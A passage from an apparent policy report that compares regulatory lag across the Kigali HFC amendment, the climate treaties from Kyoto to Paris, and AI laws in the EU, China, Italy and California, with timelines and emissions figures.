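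The parties first discussed the proposal in July 2009, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–18 July 2009* (2009) describes the delegates as upbeat at the end. The United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal in 2010. The talks then stalled over whether to negotiate at all. Down To Earth's *No decision taken on setting up contact group* explains that the parties' practice is to make an official decision on a subject only after a smaller "contact group" has formally discussed it. A country can therefore stop a proposal without arguing against its contents by keeping a contact group from forming.

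India, China, Argentina and others did this at the 2011 meeting in Bali, according to IISD. In 2012 India, China, Brazil and Cuba were among the countries that objected that HFCs lay outside the ozone treaty because they don't deplete ozone. According to IISD, Micronesia replied that the treaty's own HCFC phase-out had caused the growth in HFCs, and that it would be "immoral" to pass the problem to the climate negotiators.

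The legal objection was serious, but some countries also had other reasons to support it. Developing countries had no binding limits under the climate treaties and would acquire some if HFCs moved to the ozone treaty. They would also have to pay for new equipment or persuade richer countries to do so. Some alternatives work less well in extreme heat, which worried countries with very hot summers.

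The ozone treaties allow a two-thirds majority to adopt an amendment, but by custom the parties decide by consensus. Outvoting China and India would also have achieved little, since neither would have had to ratify the amendment.

The first breakthrough came in June 2013, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on phasing down HFCs through the Montreal Protocol's institutions, while leaving the counting and reporting of emissions to the climate treaties. The G20, a group of large economies that includes India, backed a similar approach a few months later. Many delegates therefore expected India to soften at that year's meeting of the ozone treaty, but it opposed even discussing the proposals, with support from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, according to Down To Earth's *Montreal Protocol*. South Africa supported a contact group, while China asked for non-binding talks. In 2014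 the Gulf states objected openly. Despite Xi's agreement with Obama, China only reminded the meeting that decisions required consensus, which Down To Earth's *No consensus on HFCs at Montreal Protocol meet* interprets as tacit opposition.

By 2015 the European Union and India had each made its own proposal, and the Pacific island proposal had gained more sponsors. That November in Dubai, the parties set up a contact group and agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016. It had taken six years and four months to get permission to negotiate, and the formal negotiation then took eleven months.

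Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) gives the technology panel's 2016 estimates of the emissions that the four proposals would avoid in developing countries by 2050 and their cost to the Multilateral Fund. The North American proposal would avoid about 76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent at a cost of $3.4 to $5.3 billion. India's, with later deadlines, would avoid 26 billion tonnes and cost $9.3 to $14.2 billion, about eight times as much per tonne. Later deadlines would cost more because countries would build more factories that used HFCs and then have to convert them. The panel admitted that HFC consumption was hard to forecast, and Saudi Arabia and several other countries complained that it had left out some conversion costs.

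The parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, shortly before 7 a.m. on 15 October 2016, after a session of nearly 24 hours. The talks had "moments of near collapse", according to IISD's *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs*. To answer the legal objection, supporters relied on the Vienna Convention, which requires its members to protect people and the environment from harm linked to changes in the ozone layer, including effects on climate.

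The draft that Chatham House recommends as a model dated from 2009, so it was ready when the formal talks began and helped them finish quickly. Negotiators still didn't settle the hardest part, which country had to cut by which date, until the last months.

### Different schedules for different countries

The parties settled that question by splitting into four groups. UNEP OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* lists each group's schedule. The percentages below are cuts from each group's baseline, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent.

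| Group | Baseline | Freeze | Steps | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | Average HFC use in 2011–2013, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | None | 10% in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Average HFC use in 2011–2013, plus 25% of the HCFC baseline | None | 5% in 2020, 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
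| Most developing countries, including China and Brazil | Average HFC use in 2020–2022, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Average HFC use in 2024–2026, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

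The baselines include part of each country's former HCFC use because companies giving up HCFCs might need HFCs for a while. This makes the early limits looser than they appear. Suppose a developing country in China's group used HFCs worth 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2020–2022 and has an HCFC baseline of the same size. Its HFC baseline is 100 plus 65 percent of 100, or 165 million tonnes, so the 2024 "freeze" lets it use 65 percent more than before. The 30 percent cut in 2035 lowers the limit to 115.5 million tonnes. The country does not have to use less than it did in 2020–2022 until 2040, when the limit drops to 82.5 million tonnes.

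Thirty-four hot countries can also delay the controls for certain air conditioners by at least four years if no suitable alternative exists. The last step comes 29 years after adoption for China's group and 31 years after adoption for India's.

Twenty countries had to ratify the amendment, and they had done so more than a year before it took effect on 1 January 2019, the earliest date the text allowed. Negotiators therefore chose the length of the wait when they adopted the amendment in 2016. For most developed countries, the first cut also applied from 2019.

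### National laws before and after Kigali

The European Union began regulating HFCs in 2006, ten years before the amendment. A law that year required companies to check equipment for leaks, recover used gas and train technicians, and banned HFCs in a few products. A separate directive required carmakers to use refrigerants with a GWP of 150 or less, first in new models and from 2017 in all new cars. The EU first limited the total amount of HFCs on its market in 2014, eight years after these laws but still two years before the global amendment, when it adopted a phase-down to about a fifth of earlier levels by 2030. In 2024 it replaced this with a phase-out of HFC consumption by 2050.

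In the United States, legislation took longer. In October 2008, two members of the House of Representatives circulated a draft bill that would have cut HFCs to between 15 and 20 percent of their earlier level by 2040, but Congress did not pass it. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to restrict some uses of HFCs under an older law on ozone-depleting chemicals, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the agency could not use that law to force companies to replace HFCs, because HFCs don't deplete ozone. India and China had raised a similar objection to regulating HFCs under the ozone treaty.

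Congress gave the EPA the power it had lacked in December 2020. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, part of a large spending and pandemic relief package, requires an 85 percent cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036, as the Kigali Amendment does. The Act came twelve years and two months after the 2008 draft. The EPA completed the first main rule within nine months, and the first cut applied from 2022. The Senate consented to ratification of the Kigali Amendment in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27. The United States had co-sponsored one of the first proposals for the amendment but became a party only six years after its adoption, when domestic law already required the same cuts.

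American manufacturers supported both the act and the treaty for commercial reasons. Honeywell and Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, had invested in newer refrigerants with a much lower GWP and held patents on them. Equipment makers wanted a single national timetable because more than a dozen states were restricting HFCs or planning to. Exporters could lose access to foreign markets, since the amendment bans trade in HFCs with countries outside it from 2033. A study commissioned by industry groups predicted that ratification would create 33,000 manufacturing jobs in the United States by 2027. Republicans with little interest in climate policy could vote for the act as an industrial measure.

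Industry supported a phase-down but not every deadline. In 2023 the EPA used another part of the AIM Act to set maximum GWPs for particular kinds of equipment. Several industry groups petitioned the agency to reconsider or went to court, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026). The EPA proposed looser limits in October 2025 and adopted most of them in May 2026.

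Under EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), new supermarket systems may use refrigerants with a GWP of up to 1,400 until 2032, where the earlier rule would have set the limit at 150 or 300. Installers may use up their stock of home air conditioners made or imported before 2025, with no deadline. Semiconductor makers have until 2030 to change some of their cooling equipment. The agency expects the changes to save $976 million by 2050. Resnick's *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff* reports that the agency also estimates they will add emissions equivalent to 68.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the same period. NRDC, the environmental group that held the 1974 press conference with Molina and Rowland, asked a federal appeals court in July to review the rule (NRDC, 2026).

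The new rule does not change the AIM Act's cuts in total production and consumption, which only Congress can change. The extra emissions equal less than 0.1 percent of what the Kigali Amendment is supposed to prevent worldwide by 2050. Still, the EPA adopted the looser rule about seven months after proposing it, while Congress took twelve years to pass the act that made such rules possible.

### The effect so far

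World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to UNEP's draft review. All but one of the developed countries met their first targets. In developing countries the decline began after 2022, well before they had to cut anything, which the review calls a significant achievement. But the decline may instead reflect how their baselines were set. For most of these countries, 2022 was the last of the three baseline years, so companies had a reason to make and buy more HFCs until then and less reason afterwards.

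Falling production does not immediately lower HFC levels in the air, partly because existing equipment leaks HFCs for years. In 2020, HFCs together added about 0.042 watts per square metre to the planet's heating, between a tenth and a sixth of what Velders and colleagues had projected for 2050 without new limits.

Results have been poor for HFC-23, the most powerful greenhouse gas on the treaty's list, with a GWP of 14,800. It is mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, and it stays in the atmosphere for about 228 years. Kigali requires parties to destroy it, as far as practicable, from 2020. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* calculates emissions from measurements at five monitoring stations and finds that they fell by only 19 percent between 2019 and 2023. Factories released about 14,100 tonnes in 2023, equivalent to more than 200 million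 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The technology for destroying the gas is well established, so the shortfall probably has more to do with enforcement than with technology.

Most of the benefit depends on future cuts. UNEP expects the amendment to prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050 and about 0.1°C of warming by mid-century. For 2100, many accounts give "up to 0.5°C". The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) reports that the UN-backed scientific assessment gives 0.3 to 0.5°C. Nobody can measure the avoided warming directly, because it is the difference between a projection with the limits and one without them. The benefit is smaller if companies would have abandoned HFCs anyway, and the estimate assumes that every country keeps to its schedule until the 2040s.

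Poorer countries will need money to do so. The treaty's technology panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need $1.23 to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. Meeting in Kigali in late 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. By then 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica. Iran, Iraq and Qatar had not; they are three of the ten countries for which negotiators had created the slowest schedule.

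## Climate: from the first warnings to the Paris Agreement

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and HFCs, but carbon dioxide comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas. These fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, so limiting emissions affects almost every factory, vehicle and home. Governments have been negotiating limits for more than 35 years. The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits, took seven years to enter into force. The Paris Agreement took less than eleven months, but it has no binding limits on emissions.

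### The warnings

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide from coal would warm the planet, but he thought people in cold countries would benefit. Science advisers to President Lyndon Johnson wrote in 1965 that the resulting climate changes could harm people, though they could estimate the size of those changes only roughly. The warning date for climate is July 1979, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first widely accepted estimate of the danger. Counting from 1965 would add almost fourteen years to the delay.

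Charney's panel compared the available climate models, looked for errors that might make the warming negligible, and found none. It estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, most likely by about 3°C. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so if *S* is the warming per doubling, *C* the present concentration and *C*₀ the concentration before industry, the eventual warming is

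Δ*T* = *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀).

The carbon dioxide concentration in 2026 is about 428 parts per million, 54 percent above the pre-industrial level, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). If it stayed there, the formula with *S* = 3 gives 3 × 0.62, or about 1.9°C of warming from carbon dioxide alone. The oceans take decades to warm, so much of that warming comes long after the emissions. According to the panel's foreword, a policy of waiting to see "may mean waiting until it is too late".

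The estimate has hardly changed since. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was also 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Climate negotiators therefore had a steadier estimate to work from than ozone negotiators did.

In June 1988, during a heatwave and drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99 percent sure the recent warming was not a chance variation. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC that year, and it first met in November. In December the UN General Assembly recognised climate change as a common concern of mankind. This resolution is a reasonable marker of official recognition, and it came more than nine years after the Charney report.

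### From the convention to Kyoto

Governments opened formal talks in early 1991 and adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. It committed them to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, to report their emissions and to keep meeting. Rich countries were to aim to return emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the United States had insisted that the target not be binding. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously, and it entered into force in March 1994.

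In December 1997, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Rich countries agreed to cut their combined emissions of six gases, including HFCs, to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. Developing countries had no limits because governments had agreed in 1995 that rich countries, which had caused most of the problem, should act first.

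The US Senate had rejected that principle in advance. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that limited rich countries without setting new commitments for developing ones over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998, but he never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

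Kyoto's ratification rule meant that this refusal nearly kept the protocol from taking effect. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, including rich ones that together had produced at least 55 percent of the rich countries' carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 percent and Russia for 17, so without both, the remaining countries could reach only about 47 percent. The rule was meant to stop the treaty from binding a few countries while their competitors stayed outside, but after the American refusal it gave Russia a veto.

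Russia had little to lose by joining. Its emissions had fallen by about a third after the Soviet economy collapsed, and its target only required it not to exceed its 1990 level. It still waited until the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and ratified in November 2004. Kyoto entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

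| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Charney report, July 1979 | General Assembly resolution, December 1988 | 9 years 5 months |
| Negotiation | Resolution, December 1988 | Adoption of the Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | 9 years |
| Waiting for legal force | Adoption, December 1997 | Entry into force, February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
| Lead time | Entry into force, February 2005 | Start of the first limits, January 2008 | 2 years 11 months |
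| Response | First limits, January 2008 | A lasting fall in world emissions | Almost 19 years so far, without one |

The first binding international limit therefore took effect 28 and a half years after the warning, nearly twice as long as for CFCs. Some companies faced limits sooner, when the European Union opened a market in emission permits for power stations and heavy industry in January 2005.

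All 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first period met their targets, although nine had to buy credits from elsewhere. Much of the combined cut came from the collapse of Soviet-bloc industry before the protocol existed. China, which had no target, nearly tripled its fossil emissions between 1997 and 2012. A second set of limits, for 2013–2020, covered fewer countries and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

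### Copenhagen and Paris

Governments hoped to agree on Kyoto's successor in Copenhagen in December 2009. Rich countries wanted China and other large developing economies to limit their emissions, but those countries refused to accept binding limits. In the last hours, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord under which each country would announce its own goal. Several countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected to the text and to the way a few leaders had written it. The talks run by consensus, so the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

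Six years later the same idea became the basis of the Paris Agreement. Its members aim to hold warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Every five years, each member must submit an emissions target of its own choosing, which is listed in a public register outside the treaty. Members must report on their progress, but the treaty does not oblige them to reach their targets, and its compliance committee cannot punish them.

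This design let governments join without changing their laws. On the final day of the Paris conference, American lawyers noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, which might have created an obligation requiring Senate consent. Officials treated the word as a drafting mistake and replaced it with "should". President Obama could then join on his own authority, relying on the 1992 convention that the Senate had already approved, as AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) explains.

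Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. To take effect, it had to be joined by 55 countries that together produced 55 percent of world emissions. The United States and China, which together produced well over a third, joined on the same day in September 2016. Many governments hurried to bring the agreement into force before the American presidential election. It took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before the vote and years earlier than most negotiators had expected.

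### Emissions beside the treaty dates

The figures below cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. Those for 1990, 2005 and 2015 are rounded because researchers keep revising their estimates for past years. The 2026 edition of the annual count raised the figures for earlier years by about 0.3 billion tonnes each, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026).

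| Year | State of the treaties | Fossil carbon dioxide, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The General Assembly calls for talks on a convention | About 23 |
| 2005 | Kyoto enters into force | About 30 |
| 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement | About 35 |
| 2025 | Ten years after Paris | 38.4 |
| 2026 | The United States leaves Paris for the second time | 38.2 (projected) |

Annual emissions have risen by about two thirds since 1990. As with CFCs, freezing emissions at today's level would not be enough, because much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports a UN Environment Programme estimate that every five years of emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

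The projected dip in 2026 is due in large part to a 1.9 percent fall in oil emissions after the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. The projection ranges from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, so an increase is still possible. Forest and peat emissions are rising, so total carbon dioxide emissions will probably still set a record of 43.3 billion tonnes.

Total greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising since 2016, but by 0.8 percent a year, down from 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The slowdown began around the time of the Paris Agreement, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the treaty caused it. China's building boom was easing by then, the pandemic cut emissions in 2020, and clean energy was becoming cheaper.

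### Estimates of what climate policy has achieved

Nobody can observe the world without climate policy, so researchers have to estimate its emissions. Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, counted 3,917 policies that 43 countries introduced from 2000 to 2022. They then tested whether a country's emissions per unit of economic output fell faster as its policies accumulated. In simplified form their model is

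log(emissions/output) = *b* × (number of policies) + country term + year term + other factors.

The country term removes lasting differences between countries, and the year term removes whatever affected all of them at once, such as a financial crisis. The estimate of *b* is −0.000554, so each extra policy is associated with emissions about 0.055 percent lower for the same output. That is tiny, but China had more than 245 policies by 2022, which together imply a reduction of about 13 percent.

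Arvanitopoulos and colleagues conclude that, across the countries they studied, policy avoided 3.1 billion tonnes of emissions in 2022, about 8 percent of that year's world fossil emissions. This is within the range of 1.3 to 5.9 billion tonnes a year that the IPCC attributed to climate policy in its last assessment. The total avoided from 2000 to 2022 is 27.5 billion tonnes, less than nine months of emissions at the 2025 rate. The model counts a strict carbon tax and a weak information campaign as one policy each, and governments that pass many climate laws may also differ from others in ways it doesn't account for.

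A stricter test produces a much smaller number. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) used an algorithm to search the records of 41 countries for sudden drops in one sector's emissions that similar countries did not share, then checked whether the government had introduced or tightened a policy within two years of each drop. It found 69 large drops, averaging 19 percent, and matched 63 of them to policies. Together these 63 saved between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. The database held about 1,500 policies, and some of the others may also have worked, because the method detects only abrupt cuts of at least 4.5 to 13 percent. It would miss a rule that lowers emissions by 1 percent a year for twenty years.

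*The effects of climate policies on emissions*, a review of 187 studies, reports a median reduction of about 5 percent a year compared with no policy, with wide variation. That figure describes a typical policy's effect on the emissions it covers, so it is weak evidence about total world emissions. Stechemesser and colleagues point out that researchers have concentrated on a few prominent policies. Those policies may be unusually effective.

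Projected warming has fallen too. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections for 2100 were 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tap chi Moi truong's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The UN Environment Programme's latest estimates are 2.8°C under policies already in place, 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and 2.1°C if they also meet their long-term promises of net-zero emissions. Part of the improvement comes from technology that might have spread without a treaty.

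### Cheap solar, wind and batteries

The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time the total capacity ever installed doubled. Capacity doubled about ten times between 2000 and the early 2020s, and ten such cuts leave 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, of the original price. Batteries have also become about 90 percent cheaper since 2010.

Policy started much of this. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which almost nobody would have bought otherwise, and German customers paid the difference on their electricity bills. Chinese manufacturers, with state support, then expanded production for Germany and other markets. Panel prices fell for buyers everywhere, including in countries with no climate policy of their own. The model of Arvanitopoulos and colleagues assigns worldwide changes like this to its year term, so it leaves out the effect of German subsidies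 on emissions in India, for example. Their estimate may therefore be too low, though nobody knows how much cheaper panels would have become without subsidies.

Solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise add. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* puts the growth in avoided emissions at about 0.5 billion tonnes in 2026, which implies that demand would have added about 0.75 billion tonnes. Clean technology would have to grow about 50% faster to offset the rest.

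Larger figures for avoided emissions do not isolate the effect of climate policy. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, calculate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025. A total that large presumably includes emissions avoided by old dams and nuclear plants, many of which governments built for reasons unrelated to the climate.

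### Exits and reversals

Canada had promised under Kyoto to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but they were more than 15 percent above that level when the government announced in December 2011 that it would leave. Its environment minister said compliance would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly for credits from abroad. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next commitment period. Canada gave the required year's notice and left two weeks before the first period ended, so it never faced the penalty.

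The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and the country rejoined under President Biden within four months. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the UN received notice, according to Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). In January 2026 his administration also began to withdraw from the 1992 UN climate convention. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that this exit is due in 2027. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin both. Lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

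The UN Environment Programme attributes part of this year's worse warming outlook to the American withdrawal. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered, according to AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The withdrawal also distorts the usual measure of progress, the gap between countries' pledges and their policies. That gap appeared to narrow in 2026, mainly because the UN stopped counting the American pledge.

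Governments have reversed domestic rules as well. Australia introduced a carbon price in July 2012 and repealed it two years later. France dropped a planned rise in fuel tax in December 2018 after weeks of protests by drivers. Canada's national carbon charge on household fuels lasted from 2019 to 2025.

### Limits on something the whole economy uses

These reversals show how hard it is to keep a restriction once ordinary people pay for it directly. Canada abolished the household charge even though most of the money went back to families as rebates, but kept a carbon price for large industrial plants. Governments have accepted international commitments on fossil fuels quickly when each could decide for itself how much to do.

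Narrower restrictions have achieved more. Coal supplied about 40 percent of Britain's electricity in 2012. In 2013 the government set a minimum carbon price for power stations, alongside subsidies for renewables and stricter pollution rules, and it later announced an end date for coal. Stechemesser and colleagues detected large drops in the power sector's emissions in 2015 and 2016, and the last coal plant closed in September 2024. The carbon price applied to few companies, which could switch to gas and wind, and households did not have to replace anything they owned.

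A cap on the compute used to train frontier AI would likewise apply to only a few developers today, but its costs would spread as more businesses came to depend on new models.

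## How long AI laws have taken within countries

No country has adopted a cap on training compute. Most AI laws so far require companies to disclose, test or report. Even these milder requirements have taken from four months to more than four years to come into force after a new capability appeared.

### Attempts to measure the lag

Hardly anyone has measured how long regulation takes to follow advances in AI. One informal analysis, which has not been peer reviewed, compares how China, the European Union, Britain and the United States responded to six advances. They include several language models, self-driving cars and AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

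The analysis uses three dates for each advance. *T*₀ is the day a developer announced the capability, *T*₁ the day a government first formally recognised it, and *T*₂ the day the first binding rule took effect. Then

recognition lag = *T*₁ − *T*₀

response lag = *T*₂ − *T*₁

and the total lag is their sum, *T*₂ − *T*₀. Recognition lag can be negative. The European Commission proposed its AI Act 19 months before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, so on this measure it recognised the danger early.

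Many laws were not yet in force when the data ended on 31 December 2025, so the analysis can give only a minimum lag for them. For example, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaFold 2 in November 2020. None of the four governments had a binding rule for tools like it 61 months later, so the lag is "more than 61 months". The analysis includes such cases because leaving them out would make governments look quicker than they were. But it cannot give a median when more than half of a government's cases are unfinished, as happened for Britain and the United States.

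For the other two governments, China and the EU, the analysis gives two sets of medians, depending on how it groups the advances. Under one grouping, the median total lag is 10.2 months for China and between 32.1 and 62.2 months for the EU. Under the other, it is 31 months for China and at least 62 months for the EU.

The European figures show why the grouping matters, because all three lags end with the same law. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, which was 62.2 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, an early language model, 32.1 months after it released ChatGPT and 28.6 months after it released GPT-4. The lags get shorter only because their starting dates are later, so they aren't evidence that the EU was getting faster. With so few laws, the individual histories are more informative than any median.

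Better data exist for only part of the process, from a bill's introduction to its enactment. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 American federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted. It reports that several enacted provisions took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment. One, concerning a research fellowship at the National Weather Service, took 664 days, and another, which set up AI training for government purchasing staff, took 445. A restriction on large companies would probably take longer than these uncontroversial provisions. But the paper gives examples, with no median, and its figures omit the time before anyone wrote a bill.

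These figures also leave out bills that failed. Legislators in American states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry group that opposes many of the bills, so about eight in nine did not become law that year.

Other work on the subject has mostly been conceptual. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots, proposes tracking how long institutions take to respond and leaves the measurement to later studies. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) counts 610 days from ChatGPT's release to the AI Act's entry into force, then simulates a faster response. Passing the law a year earlier cuts the simulated burden on society by 64 percent, while phasing it in over one year instead of two cuts it by 30 percent. But this follows largely from how the model is built. It places the midpoint of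 the response at

*L* + *D*/2,

where *L* is the time taken to legislate and *D* the time taken to phase the law in. Taking a year off *L* brings the midpoint forward by a year, and taking a year off *D* brings it forward by only six months.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set safety requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which customers can use for almost anything.

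When ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, the EU's AI Act had been under negotiation for 19 months. The European Parliament responded by adding duties for developers of such models to its version of the law in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead, partly to protect young European AI companies. Negotiators reached a deal in December after three days of talks, and member governments gave final approval in May 2024. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three years and three months after it was proposed.

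Its requirements then took effect in stages, starting with the bans in February 2025 and the duties on developers of general-purpose models that August. These developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those whose models used more than 10²⁵ operations in training must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

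The Commission could not enforce these duties for their first year. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or order it to limit a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The act requires testing and disclosure, but it does not require developers to get permission to train a model or limit a model's size.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the requirements in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It moved the requirements for uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to 2 August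 2028. It also bans, from December 2026, AI tools for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The EU took 39 months to bring the act into force and eight to postpone a large part of it. Similarly, the American law on HFCs took twelve years, and the looser limits took seven months. The changes were faster partly because an amendment starts from an existing text and the approaching deadline gave everyone a reason to finish. The EU package that postponed parts of the act also added bans, which shows that a legislature can add restrictions quickly by amendment too.

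A slow law may also regulate the wrong thing by the time it applies, as the policy writer Anton Leicht argues in his July 2025 essay *A Moving Target*. The AI Act's drafters first targeted finished products. After powerful general models appeared, they added a threshold for training compute. Developers then began to improve models by letting them compute for longer while answering a question, which the threshold does not count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same problem with compute thresholds.

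Leicht concludes that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write comprehensive rules, though he favoured disclosure requirements, which make sense whatever form the technology takes. His argument is weaker against a ban on training the largest models, because lawmakers could write one without predicting how companies will use those models. They would still have to define a large model, and his argument applies fully to that definition.

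### China and Italy

China was faster. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release. It issued the final text with six other agencies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August, 258 days after the release.

Existing laws on data and cybersecurity gave the agencies authority to issue the regulation without a vote in the legislature. The agencies had also recently written rules for recommendation algorithms and for "deep synthesis", which covers AI-made images, audio and text, so they could reuse definitions and a registration system. Much of the regulation concerns political content, which the Chinese state already policed in every other medium.

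The measures require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion. This resembles licensing, but applies only to release. The final text exempts research and development that does not reach the public in China, so a Chinese company can train a model of any size. It also drops the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content.

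Italy acted even faster. On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and a question about age.

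One regulator therefore kept a leading AI product out of a large country for four weeks. Its order relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the Commission had proposed in January 2012 and which began to apply in May 2018. Italy's 120 days thus followed more than six years of work on a law not designed for chatbots, so the regulator could demand changes only over privacy. It had no authority to ask whether the model could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI continued its development work during the block.

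### American states

American state legislatures have moved faster than Congress. In February 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training such a model, developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

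California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Leicht thinks the bill would have been out of date within a year, because newer models would have been hard to classify under its compute threshold.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It applies above the same compute threshold, and its main duties fall on companies that earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It took effect on 1 January 2026, almost 23 months after Wiener introduced the first bill. To get a law, California gave up the first bill's restriction on release and required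 only disclosure.

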